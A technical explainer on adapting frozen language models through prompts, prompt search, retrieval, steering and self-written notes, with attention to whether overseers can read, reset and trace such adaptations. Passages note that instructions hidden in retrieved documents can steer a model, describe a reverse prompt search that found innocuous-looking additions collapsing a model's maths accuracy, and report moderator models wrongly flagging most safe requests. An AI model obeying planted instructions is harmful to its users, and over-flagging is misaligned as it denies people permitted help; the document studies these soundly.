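# Adapting a language model without changing its weights: prompts, retrieval, memory and controllers on hidden states

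## What can change when a model's weights cannot

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training sets and that govern this computation. The traditional way to change what a trained model does is fine-tuning, which changes the weights through further training on narrower data. Developers now often leave the weights unchanged and instead give the model instructions or worked examples, let it search a store of documents, have it keep notes on its own attempts, or attach a small network that alters its internal activity as it runs. A model whose own weights do not change during such adaptation is called a frozen model. The part that does change is called the adaptive state, which may be a prompt, a set of stored records, some notes, or a vector or matrix of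 numbers.

### Tokens, hidden states and attention

Almost every language model in use is a Transformer, a network design from 2017. A Transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers), called an embedding, for each token. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to every token's vector. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the small open model that *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) focuses on, has 28 layers and hidden states of 3,584 numbers. A prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore produces 28,000 hidden states, or about 100 million numbers, before the model starts its answer.

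Within a layer, a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately, and attention lets information pass between tokens. For attention, the layer multiplies each hidden state by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of token *t* with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the match scores into proportions, and mixes the values accordingly:

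$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t} a_{ti}\,v_i,\qquad a_{ti}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $q$, $k$ and $v$ are queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the dimension of a key. After the last layer, the model rescales the final hidden state and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. This gives a score for each token, and the model converts the scores to probabilities. A researcher can apply the same readout to an earlier layer. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) covers a family of such methods, called "lenses". The simplest is the logit lens, which applies this readout directly and gives a rough picture of the model's prediction at that layer.

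Because tokens cannot attend to later ones, the keys and values of earlier tokens stay valid as the text grows. Serving software stores them in memory, in the key-value cache. *PreFT* (Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes the two phases that result. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. In decode, it produces one token at a time and loads the cache at every step. The context (the text the model can attend to) reaches later tokens only through these stored keys and values. So anything that alters them, whether a sentence in the prompt or a vector added to some layer during prefill, continues to affect the answer until the software clears the cache. A frozen model can therefore behave very differently from one occasion to the next, because its fixed matrices multiply different values.

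### Why leave the weights alone

The most familiar reason to leave a model's weights fixed is the hardware needed to train them. Full fine-tuning must hold in memory the weights, a gradient for each weight and the optimiser's running averages, the last two often at higher precision. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* states that full fine-tuning usually needs an order of magnitude more accelerators than running the same model.

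Training a model on one task can also erode abilities it had before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) points out that correcting even a single fact, such as the name of a head of state, risks side effects on other capabilities. It adds that one set of weights serves millions of users with different histories and preferences, and nothing in the weights distinguishes one user from another. A provider could train a separate copy for each user, but would then have to store and serve all the copies. With a frozen model, users share the weights and each has a comparatively small adaptive state.

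The last reason to leave the weights alone is that other changes are easier to undo. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) define reversibility as how far someone can remove or alter an adaptation and leave the model otherwise unaffected. They rate full fine-tuning poorly on this measure and prompting well. One can undo fine-tuning by restoring a backup of the old weights, but reloading billions of numbers is a clumsy way to switch off a behaviour for one user or one request.

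A model can adapt well with its weights frozen. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared ways of adapting one 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, with and without weight updates. They arranged 109 tasks into four streams, each set in one environment: a code repository, a suite of apps, a simulated laboratory or a database. The agent attempted the tasks in sequence, and the researchers scored each one before the agent could learn from it. With no adaptation, the agent succeeded 28.8% of the time. Replaying its own past attempts in the context, with the weights frozen, raised the average to 49.4%, a larger gain than any weight update achieved alone. Adding reinforcement learning on the weights raised it to 51.6%.

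That is a strong result for frozen weights, though it comes from one fairly small model and streams of at most 44 tasks. Agents with replayed experience looked things up less often, which saved effort, but they also frequently skipped inspecting the current task and checking their work. The weight updates helped restore both behaviors. The context window is also finite, old and new experiences must share it, and every extra token takes computation.

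### Two questions that sort the methods

The literature classifies these methods in several ways, mostly by where they intervene. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), a software toolkit from IBM, distinguishes four kinds of control over a model with weights $\theta$ that produces output $p_\theta(x)$ on prompt $x$. Input control changes the prompt to $\sigma(x)$, giving $p_\theta(\sigma(x))$. Structural control changes the weights or the architecture, giving $p_{\theta'}(x)$. State control changes hidden states or attention during the run, giving $p_\theta^{h}(x)$. Output control applies a function $d$ to the predictions, giving $d(p_\theta)(x)$. Freezing the weights rules out structural control in its usual form and leaves text, hidden states and output probabilities as places to intervene.

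This establishes how an adaptation enters the computation, but it groups together things that an overseer would want to distinguish. A sentence from the system prompt, a paragraph from a company database and a note that the model wrote to itself last week all enter as text. But a developer wrote the first, anyone with access to the database may have edited the second, and perhaps no person has ever read the third. The location of the adaptive state is therefore a separate question. Location also determines how long the state lasts. Zhou and colleagues observe that context is ephemeral, and that a new session starts without some of the earlier state unless something outside the context has preserved it.

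| Method | Location of the adaptive state | How it enters | Least access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Prompt | As text | Text interface |
| Retrieval | External store | As text | Text interface |
| Reflection, self-updating memory | Notes the model writes | As text | Text interface |
| Soft prompt, prefix | Learned vectors | As extra positions in the context | Weights |
| Steering vector, controller | Vector or matrix, often with a small network | As a change to hidden states | Hidden states of the running model |
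| Decoding-time control | A rule or a scoring model | As a change to output probabilities | Token probabilities and control of sampling |

A steering vector is a fixed direction added to hidden states to make a behaviour more or less likely. A controller is a small trained network that uses the hidden states to compute how to change them. A stateful controller also carries its own vector or matrix from one token or turn to the next.

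The table omits methods that only add computation, such as letting a model think for longer or sampling ten answers and choosing the best. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes learning during use, which makes a lasting or semi-lasting change of state, from extra computation, which typically leaves no change once the model has answered. A method has an adaptive state to inspect only if such a change remains.

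### Soft prompts, LoRA and the boundary

A soft prompt is a sequence of learned vectors placed before the text's token embeddings. These vectors need not correspond to any words. Prefix tuning instead adds learned keys and values to every attention block. Both methods use gradient descent, which propagates the error in the model's output back through the frozen layers but updates only the added vectors.

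What improves depends on where the adaptation enters the model. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) adapted one frozen model, Gemma 2 2B, to a task of assigning labels to online comments. They used a soft prompt, a prefix and GEPA, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the instruction. When the scoring ignored the order of the labels, most of GEPA's advantage over the starting instruction disappeared, so the better wording had mainly helped the model format its answer correctly. The soft prompt and the prefix, which are learned vectors, kept their gains. Under this scoring, where 1 is perfect, GEPA's instruction scored 0.678, the soft prompt 0.777 and the prefix 0.805. This is one task on a small model, which is too little evidence to conclude that text affects only format.

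LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the harder case. It replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant and $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. For a square matrix of width 3,584, $W$ has about 12.8 million entries, while $B$ and $A$ at rank 8 have about 57,000 between them. Training moves only $B$ and $A$. Afterwards an engineer has a choice, which LMSYS (2023) sets out as the two sides of an identity, $x(W+AB) = xW + xAB$ (with the letters the other way round). One can add the product into the weights, and later subtract it again, or leave $W$ untouched and compute the extra term separately. Apart from rounding, the outputs are the same.

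Researchers differ on whether a model adapted with LoRA counts as frozen. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues define LoRA as an adapter on a frozen base model, while Mirtaheri and colleagues use LoRA for all their weight updates and contrast it with agents whose weights stay frozen. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) classifies both LoRA and learned prompts as "parametric update". These writers agree on the facts but apply different tests. A model with LoRA is frozen if the word means only that its original weights have not been overwritten. If it means that no gradient descent took place, the term excludes models adapted with LoRA, soft prompts or most controllers.

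This report treats a model as frozen if its own matrices still compute the same function of their inputs. LoRA therefore counts as a change of weights, and the report includes it only for comparison. Soft prompts and prefixes count as adaptation of a frozen model because they give the unchanged matrices new inputs. Controllers also count, because although training one usually takes gradient descent, often with gradients passed back through the model's layers, it updates only the controller's parameters.

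The line between changing a model's weights and leaving them fixed is partly a convention, and some methods are hard to classify. A fixed vector added to a layer's output at every token is arithmetically a bias term, which an engineer could store among the weights. More generally, changing a matrix by $\Delta W$ shifts its output for an input $x$ by $\Delta W x$, which is a change in activations. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) develops this into a first-order equivalence, which holds for small changes but may fail for large ones. In its experiments, interventions on activations came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% as many parameters. *Generative Adapter* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) is hard to classify for a different reason. It trains a generator once, and the generator then converts a document or a conversation into adapter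 weights in a single pass. This adaptation step changes the weights without gradient descent.

Whether an adaptation counts as modifying the model can matter in law. Afdideh and colleagues note that the EU AI Act imposes obligations when a system undergoes "substantial modification" but gives no technical definition of fine-tuning. The European Commission's guidelines use a threshold of one third of the original training compute. Steering needs almost no compute, so it would never reach that threshold, however much it changed the model's behaviour.

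### What access each method needs

Anyone who can send text to a model and get text back can write prompts, retrieve documents and maintain notes. Automatic prompt optimisation needs no further access, since a search over wordings requires scores but not gradients. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls this level of access black-box and contrasts it with white-box access, which also exposes token probabilities, hidden states, gradients or parameters.

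Commercial services often fall in between. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) reports that OpenAI's and Google's interfaces can return probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position, and *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) gives 20 as the usual maximum. This is a small fraction of the vocabulary, which often exceeds 100,000 tokens. Callers can read these probabilities, but rescoring the full distribution before the service picks a token requires control of the sampling step.

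Researchers can alter hidden states only if they run the model themselves or its host agrees to insert the change. Training a soft prompt also requires gradients, but researchers can compute the simplest steering vectors from recorded activations alone, by averaging and subtracting them. In practice, these requirements limit outside researchers to models with published weights.

Customers of closed models are losing access to the weights, even indirect access. OpenAI stopped offering self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Models already tuned will run only until OpenAI retires their base model. A prompt or a file of notes can be reused with the successor model, though it may work less well. A vector of 3,584 numbers has no meaning in a model of another width, and probably none in a different model of the same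 width.

### Read, set, reset, trace

Success rates alone do not show whether anyone can oversee an adaptation. Four further questions apply to every method in the table.

When the adaptive state is text, an observer can usually read what it holds before the system acts on it. When it is a vector, the observer can see the numbers but not what they mean. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) concerns facts about users stored as shifts in activations, and it notes that such a shift is not human-readable, which complicates inspection and deletion. A soft prompt can be translated into its nearest words, but Aleksandrov and colleagues warn that such translations can be unfaithful. A probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states, can recover a particular property, but only one for which it had labeled training data. The probe in *Confidence Without Cause* works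 from the last token of the prompt, before the model has generated anything.

Setting the state means giving it a value that has the intended meaning. An operator can tell a model that a user dislikes coriander by writing a sentence that says so. Writing numbers into a vector is just as easy, but finding the numbers that mean "dislikes coriander" takes a procedure, which can go wrong. In the study of steering as memory, a naive version of the method could recall a dislike as a like, and the model sometimes presented an injected memory as a trait of its own.

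Resetting a system means returning its state to an earlier value and recovering the earlier behaviour. Deleting the adaptive state may not be enough, because its effects can outlive it. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues apply their adapters only while the model processes the prompt, then discard them. On reinforcement learning tasks, these adapters still came close to the performance of ordinary ones that stay active throughout, because their influence remained in the cached keys and values. A full reset therefore has to clear the cache and, in a system that keeps notes, anything the model wrote while the adaptive state was active.

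Tracing means determining whether a particular answer would have been different without a given record, note or vector. A change in the model's hidden states is poor evidence of this, since Aleksandrov and colleagues found that meaningless padding shifted them too. Successfully changing a model's behaviour does not explain it either, and Ostermann and colleagues caution that steering complicates attribution and accountability because operators can switch it on and off during use. The four properties need not go together. For example, a steering vector is hard to read but easy to remove, and someone can read every line of a long file of notes without knowing which one produced the answer.

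## Supplying text: prompts and retrieved documents

The simplest adaptive state is a prompt written by a person. It usually contains instructions that describe the task, and sometimes worked examples that pair a sample input with the desired output. An instruction might ask the model to label a product review "positive" or "negative". Three labelled reviews would convey the same request and also show that the answer should be a single lower-case word. Examples are good for conveying details that people forget to specify, but they take up more of the context than instructions do.

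### Searching for a better prompt

People improve prompts by trial and error, and automatic prompt optimisation turns this into a loop that a program can run. The program proposes a new wording, scores it on a development set (tasks with known answers), keeps it if the score has improved, and repeats until its budget runs out. With the weights $\theta$ fixed, it looks for the prompt $\pi$ with the highest average score:

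$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mu\big(f_\theta(\pi,x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta(\pi,x_i)$ is the model's output on task $i$, $y_i$ is the correct answer, and $\mu$ is a score between 0 and 1. Researchers then test the selected prompt on a separate test set, because the search may have overfitted it to the development set.

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto; Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) revises prompts based on what went wrong with earlier ones. It starts with a pool that contains only a simple seed prompt. In each round, it picks a prompt from the pool, runs it on a small batch of training tasks, and collects the model's outputs along with any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message. A language model reads these and writes a revised prompt, which GEPA tries on the same batch. GEPA adds the revision to the pool only if the score improves, and then runs it on the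 full validation set. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on that set.

The "Pareto" part of GEPA is how it chooses which prompt to revise next. It records which prompts score best on each validation task, drops any that another prompt dominates, and samples from the rest in proportion to the number of tasks on which they score best. A prompt with a mediocre average therefore stays in the pool if it is the only one that solves a particular task. GEPA selects prompts this way because always revising the best overall prompt can leave the search stuck on one idea.

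The resulting prompts can be long and specific. For one step of a question-answering system, the seed prompt was a single line asking for a search query, given the question and a summary of the first search's results. GEPA's version is about a page long. It includes an explanation that the first search usually covers only one of the things the question involves, and an instruction to search for the missing one. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question concerns the wider region, the query should name the region.

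Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six benchmarks. With the open model Qwen3 8B, it raised the average score from 45.2 to 54.9, using between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts per benchmark (a rollout is one attempt at a task, plus its scoring). Scores rose by 20 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, but by less than 2 on a test of following instructions. The researchers also trained LoRA weights for Qwen3 8B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. GRPO reached an average of 48.9 with 24,000 rollouts per benchmark, and beat GEPA only on a set of competition mathematics problems. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average from 53.0 to 65.2.

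### Which gains hold up

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (October 2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran the official GEPA code on two newer models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. On 250 held-out problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen. On HotpotQA, GEPA improved neither model's score. DeepSeek's fell by an insignificant 0.6 points, and for Qwen the search returned the seed prompt unchanged. Both models were given the relevant paragraphs and started at about 82 out of 100, whereas the Qwen3 8B system had to search for its evidence and started at 42. The two set-ups score answers differently, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that GEPA helps most where a simple prompt leaves a lot of room for improvement.

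Much of what GEPA fixed for DeepSeek was the format of its answers. The winning mathematics prompt included instructions to output only the final answer in a box, to prefer exact values to decimals, and to write multiple-choice letters in the form the scoring program required. Aleksandrov and colleagues had found much the same when using GEPA for labelling comments. Such gains are useful when software has to parse the answers, but they don't show that the model has become better at mathematics.

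Giummarra and colleagues also explain why a gain on the development set can vanish. If an optimiser tries $k$ prompts on the same $n$ tasks and keeps the best, the winner will look better than the seed even when none of them is. The expected size of this illusion is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference in score between the two prompts. In the DeepSeek run on HotpotQA, $\sigma$ was 0.181, $n$ was 100 and $k$ was 9, which gives 3.8 points. GEPA's apparent gain was 1.3 points, and it disappeared on the test set. On MATH-500 the formula gives 3.4 points, and GEPA's gain of 6.0 largely survived. The formula is only a rough guide. With SkillOpt, an optimiser that edits a document of advice placed in the context, a gain of 15.6 points for Qwen on the selection set became a loss of 3.2 on the test set.

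Researchers disagree about which parts of GEPA matter. In the original experiments on four benchmarks, Pareto selection gained 12.4 points, while always revising the highest-scoring prompt gained 6.1. *GEPA-Curator* (2026), one of several successors, found little difference between the two and dropped Pareto selection. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) revises several prompts at once and runs 20 full validations where GEPA runs 30; its variants lead on seven of ten combinations of model and dataset. GEPA's search loop may also be unnecessary. In *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026), a coding agent made one pass over a fixed pool of data and wrote a prompt that gained 16.6 points on average over four benchmarks, while GEPA gained 10.9 from the same pool. On one of these, a telecoms customer-service task, GEPA's prompt scored lower than the starting prompt. Good validation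 data may matter more than the search method. With separate validation data and access to the task environment, GEPA beat the coding agent on a retail task, by 46.7 to 40.0, though GEPA's own results varied by about 8 points.

A prompt search can fail to find a better prompt, and its result depends partly on chance. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), GEPA used about 8,000 rollouts to try to match a model's endorsement of users' actions to human responses, but never improved on the original prompt. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), three runs of GEPA with Claude Opus 4.8 reached validation scores of 1.0, 0.55 and 1.0.

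A better score can also come with changes that the score does not measure. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) used GEPA to improve Qwen3-8B at noughts and crosses. The model got stronger, but the number of distinct games in 200 played against one opponent fell from 96 to 6. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), an optimised prompt improved two measures by 1.5 and 2.8 points, but it was 1,599 tokens long, compared with 358 for the hand-written one.

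It is also unclear how well these prompts carry over to other models. Prompts that GEPA optimised for Qwen3 8B improved GPT-4.1 Mini's scores by 9 points on average. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), however, a hand-written prompt beat GEPA's on both benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, after GEPA had optimised its prompt using a different model. An optimised prompt therefore needs retesting when the model changes.

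### When the wording changes but the meaning does not

If wording affects results, any single measurement partly reflects the wording. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 Mini to paraphrase questions from four benchmarks and discarded any paraphrase that failed automatic checks of its meaning. Human annotators agreed that the remaining pairs matched in meaning 92–98% of the time. The researchers then put the questions to 13 models, with random sampling turned off so that answers would not vary by chance.

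Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points when questions were reworded. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 went from 94.0% on the original wording to 89.7% across all wordings. Individual answers were much less stable, and for up to 23% of questions the grade on the original wording differed from the most common grade across the wordings. Most of these changes cancel out in the averages, because some answers go from right to wrong while others go from wrong to right. On factual questions, GPT-3.5's grade changed on 21.8% of questions when the researchers used the most common grade instead of the original one, but its accuracy fell by only 2.3 points.

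All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be steadier. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 prompts about whom or what to attend to first and found no statistically reliable shift in the choices of four models. This result is also an average, so it could hide changes in individual answers that cancel out.

Superficial changes can have larger effects than paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing only a prompt's formatting moved accuracy by up to 76 points. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested models as content moderators that answer with a letter for "flag" or "do not flag". On XSTest, which includes safe requests that look dangerous, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 97% of the safe ones. Swapping the two letters reduced this to 33%, and rewording the policy reduced it to 49%. Qwen2.5-7B's rate stayed between 16% and 24% with all of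 these prompts. With Gemma-2-9B on another benchmark, the same swap reduced false alarms from 26% to 4% but raised misses from 6% to 46%. Testing only one of these prompts would mislead a company about which mistakes to expect.

Prompt wording also affects evaluation, because researchers often use a second language model to grade answers. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the graders' instructions and found low agreement between the resulting grades, even though human annotators had judged the instructions largely equivalent. A fair comparison between a prompt and another method therefore needs several wordings of the task prompt, and preferably of the grader's prompt too.

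### From a question to a passage

A fixed prompt can't contain everything a user might ask about. Retrieval instead selects text for each request from an external store. For example, if a customer asks a shop's assistant whether headphones can be returned after 40 days, retrieval can select text about returns.

Before any questions arrive, software divides the shop's documents into chunks, typically of a few hundred tokens. If the general rule (returns within 30 days) and an exception (60 days for audio equipment) are in different chunks, a search may find one without the other, so many systems let neighbouring chunks overlap. The software then builds an index. A keyword index lists, for each word, the chunks that contain it. A vector index stores a vector for each chunk, called an embedding. The embedding comes from an encoder, a network trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar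 meanings.

When the question arrives, the system scores the chunks against it. BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, gives credit for each shared word, with more for rare words and less for repetition and long chunks. A vector search encodes the question $x$ as $q(x)$ and compares it with the embedding $d(z)$ of each chunk $z$, often by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(x,z)=\frac{q(x)\cdot d(z)}{\lVert q(x)\rVert\,\lVert d(z)\rVert}$$

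Keyword search is good at finding product codes and names, while vector search can match "send back" with "return". The system inserts the few highest-scoring chunks into the prompt next to the question, sometimes after a slower model has re-ranked a longer list. The model processes these chunks as ordinary tokens, so an instruction hidden in a document can influence it just as the developer's instructions do.

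Patrick Lewis and colleagues named this approach retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in 2020. They also trained the model's weights, which later systems generally leave frozen. In their formulation, the probability of an answer $y$ is a weighted sum over the retrieved documents:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{z\in \text{top-}k(x)}p(z\mid x)\;p_\theta(y\mid x,z)$$

The first factor is the search score, converted to a probability, and the second is the probability that the model gives the answer after reading that document. Suppose the exception for audio equipment has weight 0.7 and the general rule 0.3, and the model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 after reading the exception and 0.2 after reading the rule. The total probability of "yes" is $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.2=0.69$, of which the exception contributes 0.63.

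This sum requires a separate run of the model for each document. Most current systems put all the selected chunks into one context and run the model once, so the model can combine facts from several chunks. But the result no longer splits into one term per document, as it did in the shop example.

A store can also hold past conversations. Many memory systems first have a model summarise them, which is a form of model-written notes. *Zero-Mem*, an open-source system, keeps the original exchanges and calls a language model only to answer the final question. According to Open Source For You's *AI Memory Without Token Costs*, one index links people and things across conversations, and another preserves the order of events. The system searches both, then applies fixed rules to remove conflicting evidence. Its storage and search operations took 57.6% less time than those of the fastest other system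 in the comparison, and its accuracy was competitive. *EdgeMem* (2026) takes a similar approach.

Keeping the originals lets an overseer check what the user said. The rules for removing conflicts should also have their own log, because if a user mentions one address in March and another in June, those rules may determine which one the model ever receives.

### Retrieval that changes the probabilities

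Retrieved material does not have to enter through the context. In a nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM, researchers run the frozen model over a body of text and store a pair for every position: the model's hidden state and the token that actually came next. In use, the system looks up the $k$ stored states closest to the current hidden state $h$ and gives each neighbour's token a share of probability that shrinks with distance:

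$$p_{\text{retrieved}}(y\mid x)\propto\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}[v_i=y]\;\exp\!\big(-d(k_i,h)/\tau\big)$$

Here $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the stored state and token of neighbour $i$, $d$ is distance, and $\tau$ controls how quickly the influence of a neighbour fades. The system then mixes this distribution with the model's own:

$$p=\lambda\,p_{\text{retrieved}}+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{model}}$$

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Decoder*, give probabilities for a sentence about an actor who "starred alongside actors Mark Strong and Derek Jacobi". The base model gave "Jacobi" a probability of 0.12%, and retrieval gave it 9.39%. With $\lambda=0.25$, a setting they use for kNN-LM, the mixture is

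$$0.25\times0.0939+0.75\times0.0012\approx0.024$$

or 2.4%, about 20 times the model's own estimate. The same mixing does harm where retrieval has little to offer. For the word "on" after "guest-starring role", the model's 45.5% and retrieval's 8.1% combine to 36.2%.

The search is also slow and needs a great deal of storage, nearly 500 GB for a collection of about 100 million tokens with the smallest GPT-2 model. Memory Decoder replaces it with a small Transformer that has learned to predict what the search would return. Cao and colleagues run the search once for each position in the training text, leaving out exact matches of a position with itself, and save the resulting distributions. They then train the small network, whose distribution is $p_{\text{mem}}$, with the loss

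$$\mathcal{L}=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{retrieved}}\,\Vert\,p_{\text{mem}}\big)-(1-\beta)\log p_{\text{mem}}(y\mid x)$$

The first term penalises differences from the search results (KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another), and the second rewards predicting the real next token. In use, $p_{\text{mem}}$ replaces $p_{\text{retrieved}}$ in the mixture. The network gives "Jacobi" a probability of 68.9%, far higher than the retriever does, probably because the second term trained it directly on the text.

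One Memory Decoder can serve any model that uses the same tokens. A single decoder with half a billion parameters lowered the perplexity of Qwen models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on biomedical, financial and legal text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step. The decoder lowered it from 7.58 to 3.67 for Qwen2.5-7B, while LoRA lowered it to 4.38. Answering with the decoder took 1.28 times as long as with the base model alone, compared with 1.51 times for retrieved text in the context and 2.17 times for kNN-LM.

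In *MLP Memory*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025), an overlapping group of researchers, train a stack of feed-forward layers, without attention, that takes one of the frozen model's hidden states and outputs a distribution over the next token. In tests on GPT-2, hidden states from about 70% of the way up the layers worked best. They estimate that a store for 5 billion tokens would need 40 TB, while the trained network needs 4 GB. These storage savings require more access to the model. Memory Decoder needs the model's probability for every token in the vocabulary, but commercial interfaces return only about 20, and MLP Memory needs hidden states as well.

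### When more text makes answers worse

Wei and colleagues compared MLP Memory with ordinary retrieval, which put the five best-scoring documents from Wikipedia into the context. These are the scores on five sets of questions:

| | Natural Questions | WebQA | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | HotpotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 23.2 | 32.1 | 56.9 | 29.2 | 22.7 | 32.8 |
| with retrieved text | 14.6 | 36.7 | 62.2 | 31.6 | 19.6 | 32.9 |
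| with MLP Memory | 27.0 | 36.6 | 57.5 | 30.0 | 25.7 | 35.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.6 | 29.3 | 57.7 | 32.1 | 21.0 | 32.1 |
| with retrieved text | 22.6 | 24.9 | 54.2 | 35.5 | 29.8 | 33.4 |
| with MLP Memory | 25.2 | 37.5 | 61.0 | 32.5 | 24.1 | 36.1 |

Retrieved text lowered the score in four of the ten cases. Llama-2's score on Natural Questions fell by more than a third, while Mistral's rose. On WebQA, Mistral's score fell and Llama-2's rose. Both models used the same retriever and the same copy of Wikipedia, so a poor search can't be the whole explanation. Wei and colleagues show one case in which the search found documents containing the right answer, but other material in them misled the model into giving a wrong one. MLP Memory improved every score in the table, though retrieved text gave a higher score in half of the cases.

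Both models are old, and current ones seem better at picking out relevant text. In the HotpotQA tests by Giummarra and colleagues, each question came with ten paragraphs, only two of them relevant, and both models tested scored about 82 with a one-line prompt. The relevant paragraphs were always included, which a real search can't guarantee. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) compared eight memory systems and found that some failed because the search missed evidence that was still in the store, and others because they had dropped the evidence when they built the store. An agent that decided what to look up only after receiving the question performed best across the full range of tasks.

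Retrieving more chunks reduces the risk of missing something but adds irrelevant text. One reason this might hurt is that the attention formula gives irrelevant tokens a share of the attention. Suppose one useful token has a match score 5 points above those of $n$ irrelevant tokens, which all score the same. Its share of attention is $e^5/(e^5+n)$, or about 60% when $n$ is 100 and 1.5% when $n$ is 10,000. To keep its 60%, its lead would have to grow from 5 to 9.6. Real models have many attention heads and can learn to give useful tokens very large leads, so this arithmetic does not predict how much accuracy a model will lose. Banerjee, Moshtaghi and colleagues report in *APEX-MEM* that in long conversations a larger context window or naive retrieval often introduces noise and makes answers less stable. Longer contexts usually contain more irrelevant material too, so it is hard to attribute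 these problems to length alone.

A small amount of irrelevant text in a prompt can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to search for harmless-looking additions to a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. The selected prompt added remarks about honey, the Nile and the sleeping habits of dolphins, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. In most cases the model ended its response with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer. A person reading the prompt would have had no reason to expect the drop in accuracy. Ordinary irrelevant text should do much less harm, because the search selected these remarks for their effect.

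### What the record contains

A retrieval system can log the exact text it inserted, the search score of each chunk, and the document and version that each came from. An operator can correct the adaptive state by editing a document, or reset it by deleting the chunk, its index entry and any cached copy. With Memory Decoder and MLP Memory, a prediction can't be traced to a passage, and removing one document's influence would probably require retraining the network. An operator can still switch the memory off by setting $\lambda$ to zero. Mixing also makes each source's share of a token's probability easy to calculate. In the "Jacobi" example, retrieval supplied 96% of it. This calculation covers one token at a time, so it doesn't include the effect of each chosen token on the text that follows.

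When text is supplied in the context, the log does not show whether the model used it. A search score measures how closely a chunk resembles the question, and a chunk can score highly even if it is false or has no effect on the answer. The model may also have known the answer already, in which case a citation to the retrieved passage is accurate but does not show where the answer came from.

Finding out whether a model uses the information it is given requires changing that information and observing the effect. *Memory as a cache* (2026) describes a way to do this for a model built around a separate memory, by giving each text the memory that belongs to its neighbour in the batch and measuring how much worse the predictions become. If the model ignored its memory, the predictions would not change. With ordinary retrieval, a tester can replace a passage with one from an unrelated question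 and run the model again. If two passages contain the same fact, though, replacing either one may leave the answer unchanged even though the model relied on both. Rewording a passage can also change the answer, so the tester needs to know how often that happens to interpret a change after the swap.

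## Letting the model write its own notes: reflection and self-updating memory

In the methods so far, the text that adapts a model comes from a person, a prompt search or a store of documents. A model can also write text for its own later use. Suppose an agent (a model that acts through tools, such as a code editor) attempts a task and a test fails. The model reads the record of its attempt, writes down a likely cause of the failure, and keeps this note in its context for the next attempt. Researchers call this reflection. A system has a self-updating memory if it keeps such notes across tasks and adds, edits and deletes notes as it works.

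### Retrying one task

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known version of this loop. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a self-reflection step turns the score and the record of the attempt into a short written lesson for the next one. The written lesson matters because a score contains little information. If an agent searches a simulated house for a mug and fails after 30 steps, a score of zero does not show which step was the mistake. A model that reads the whole record can guess, for example, that the agent should have looked in the kitchen first.

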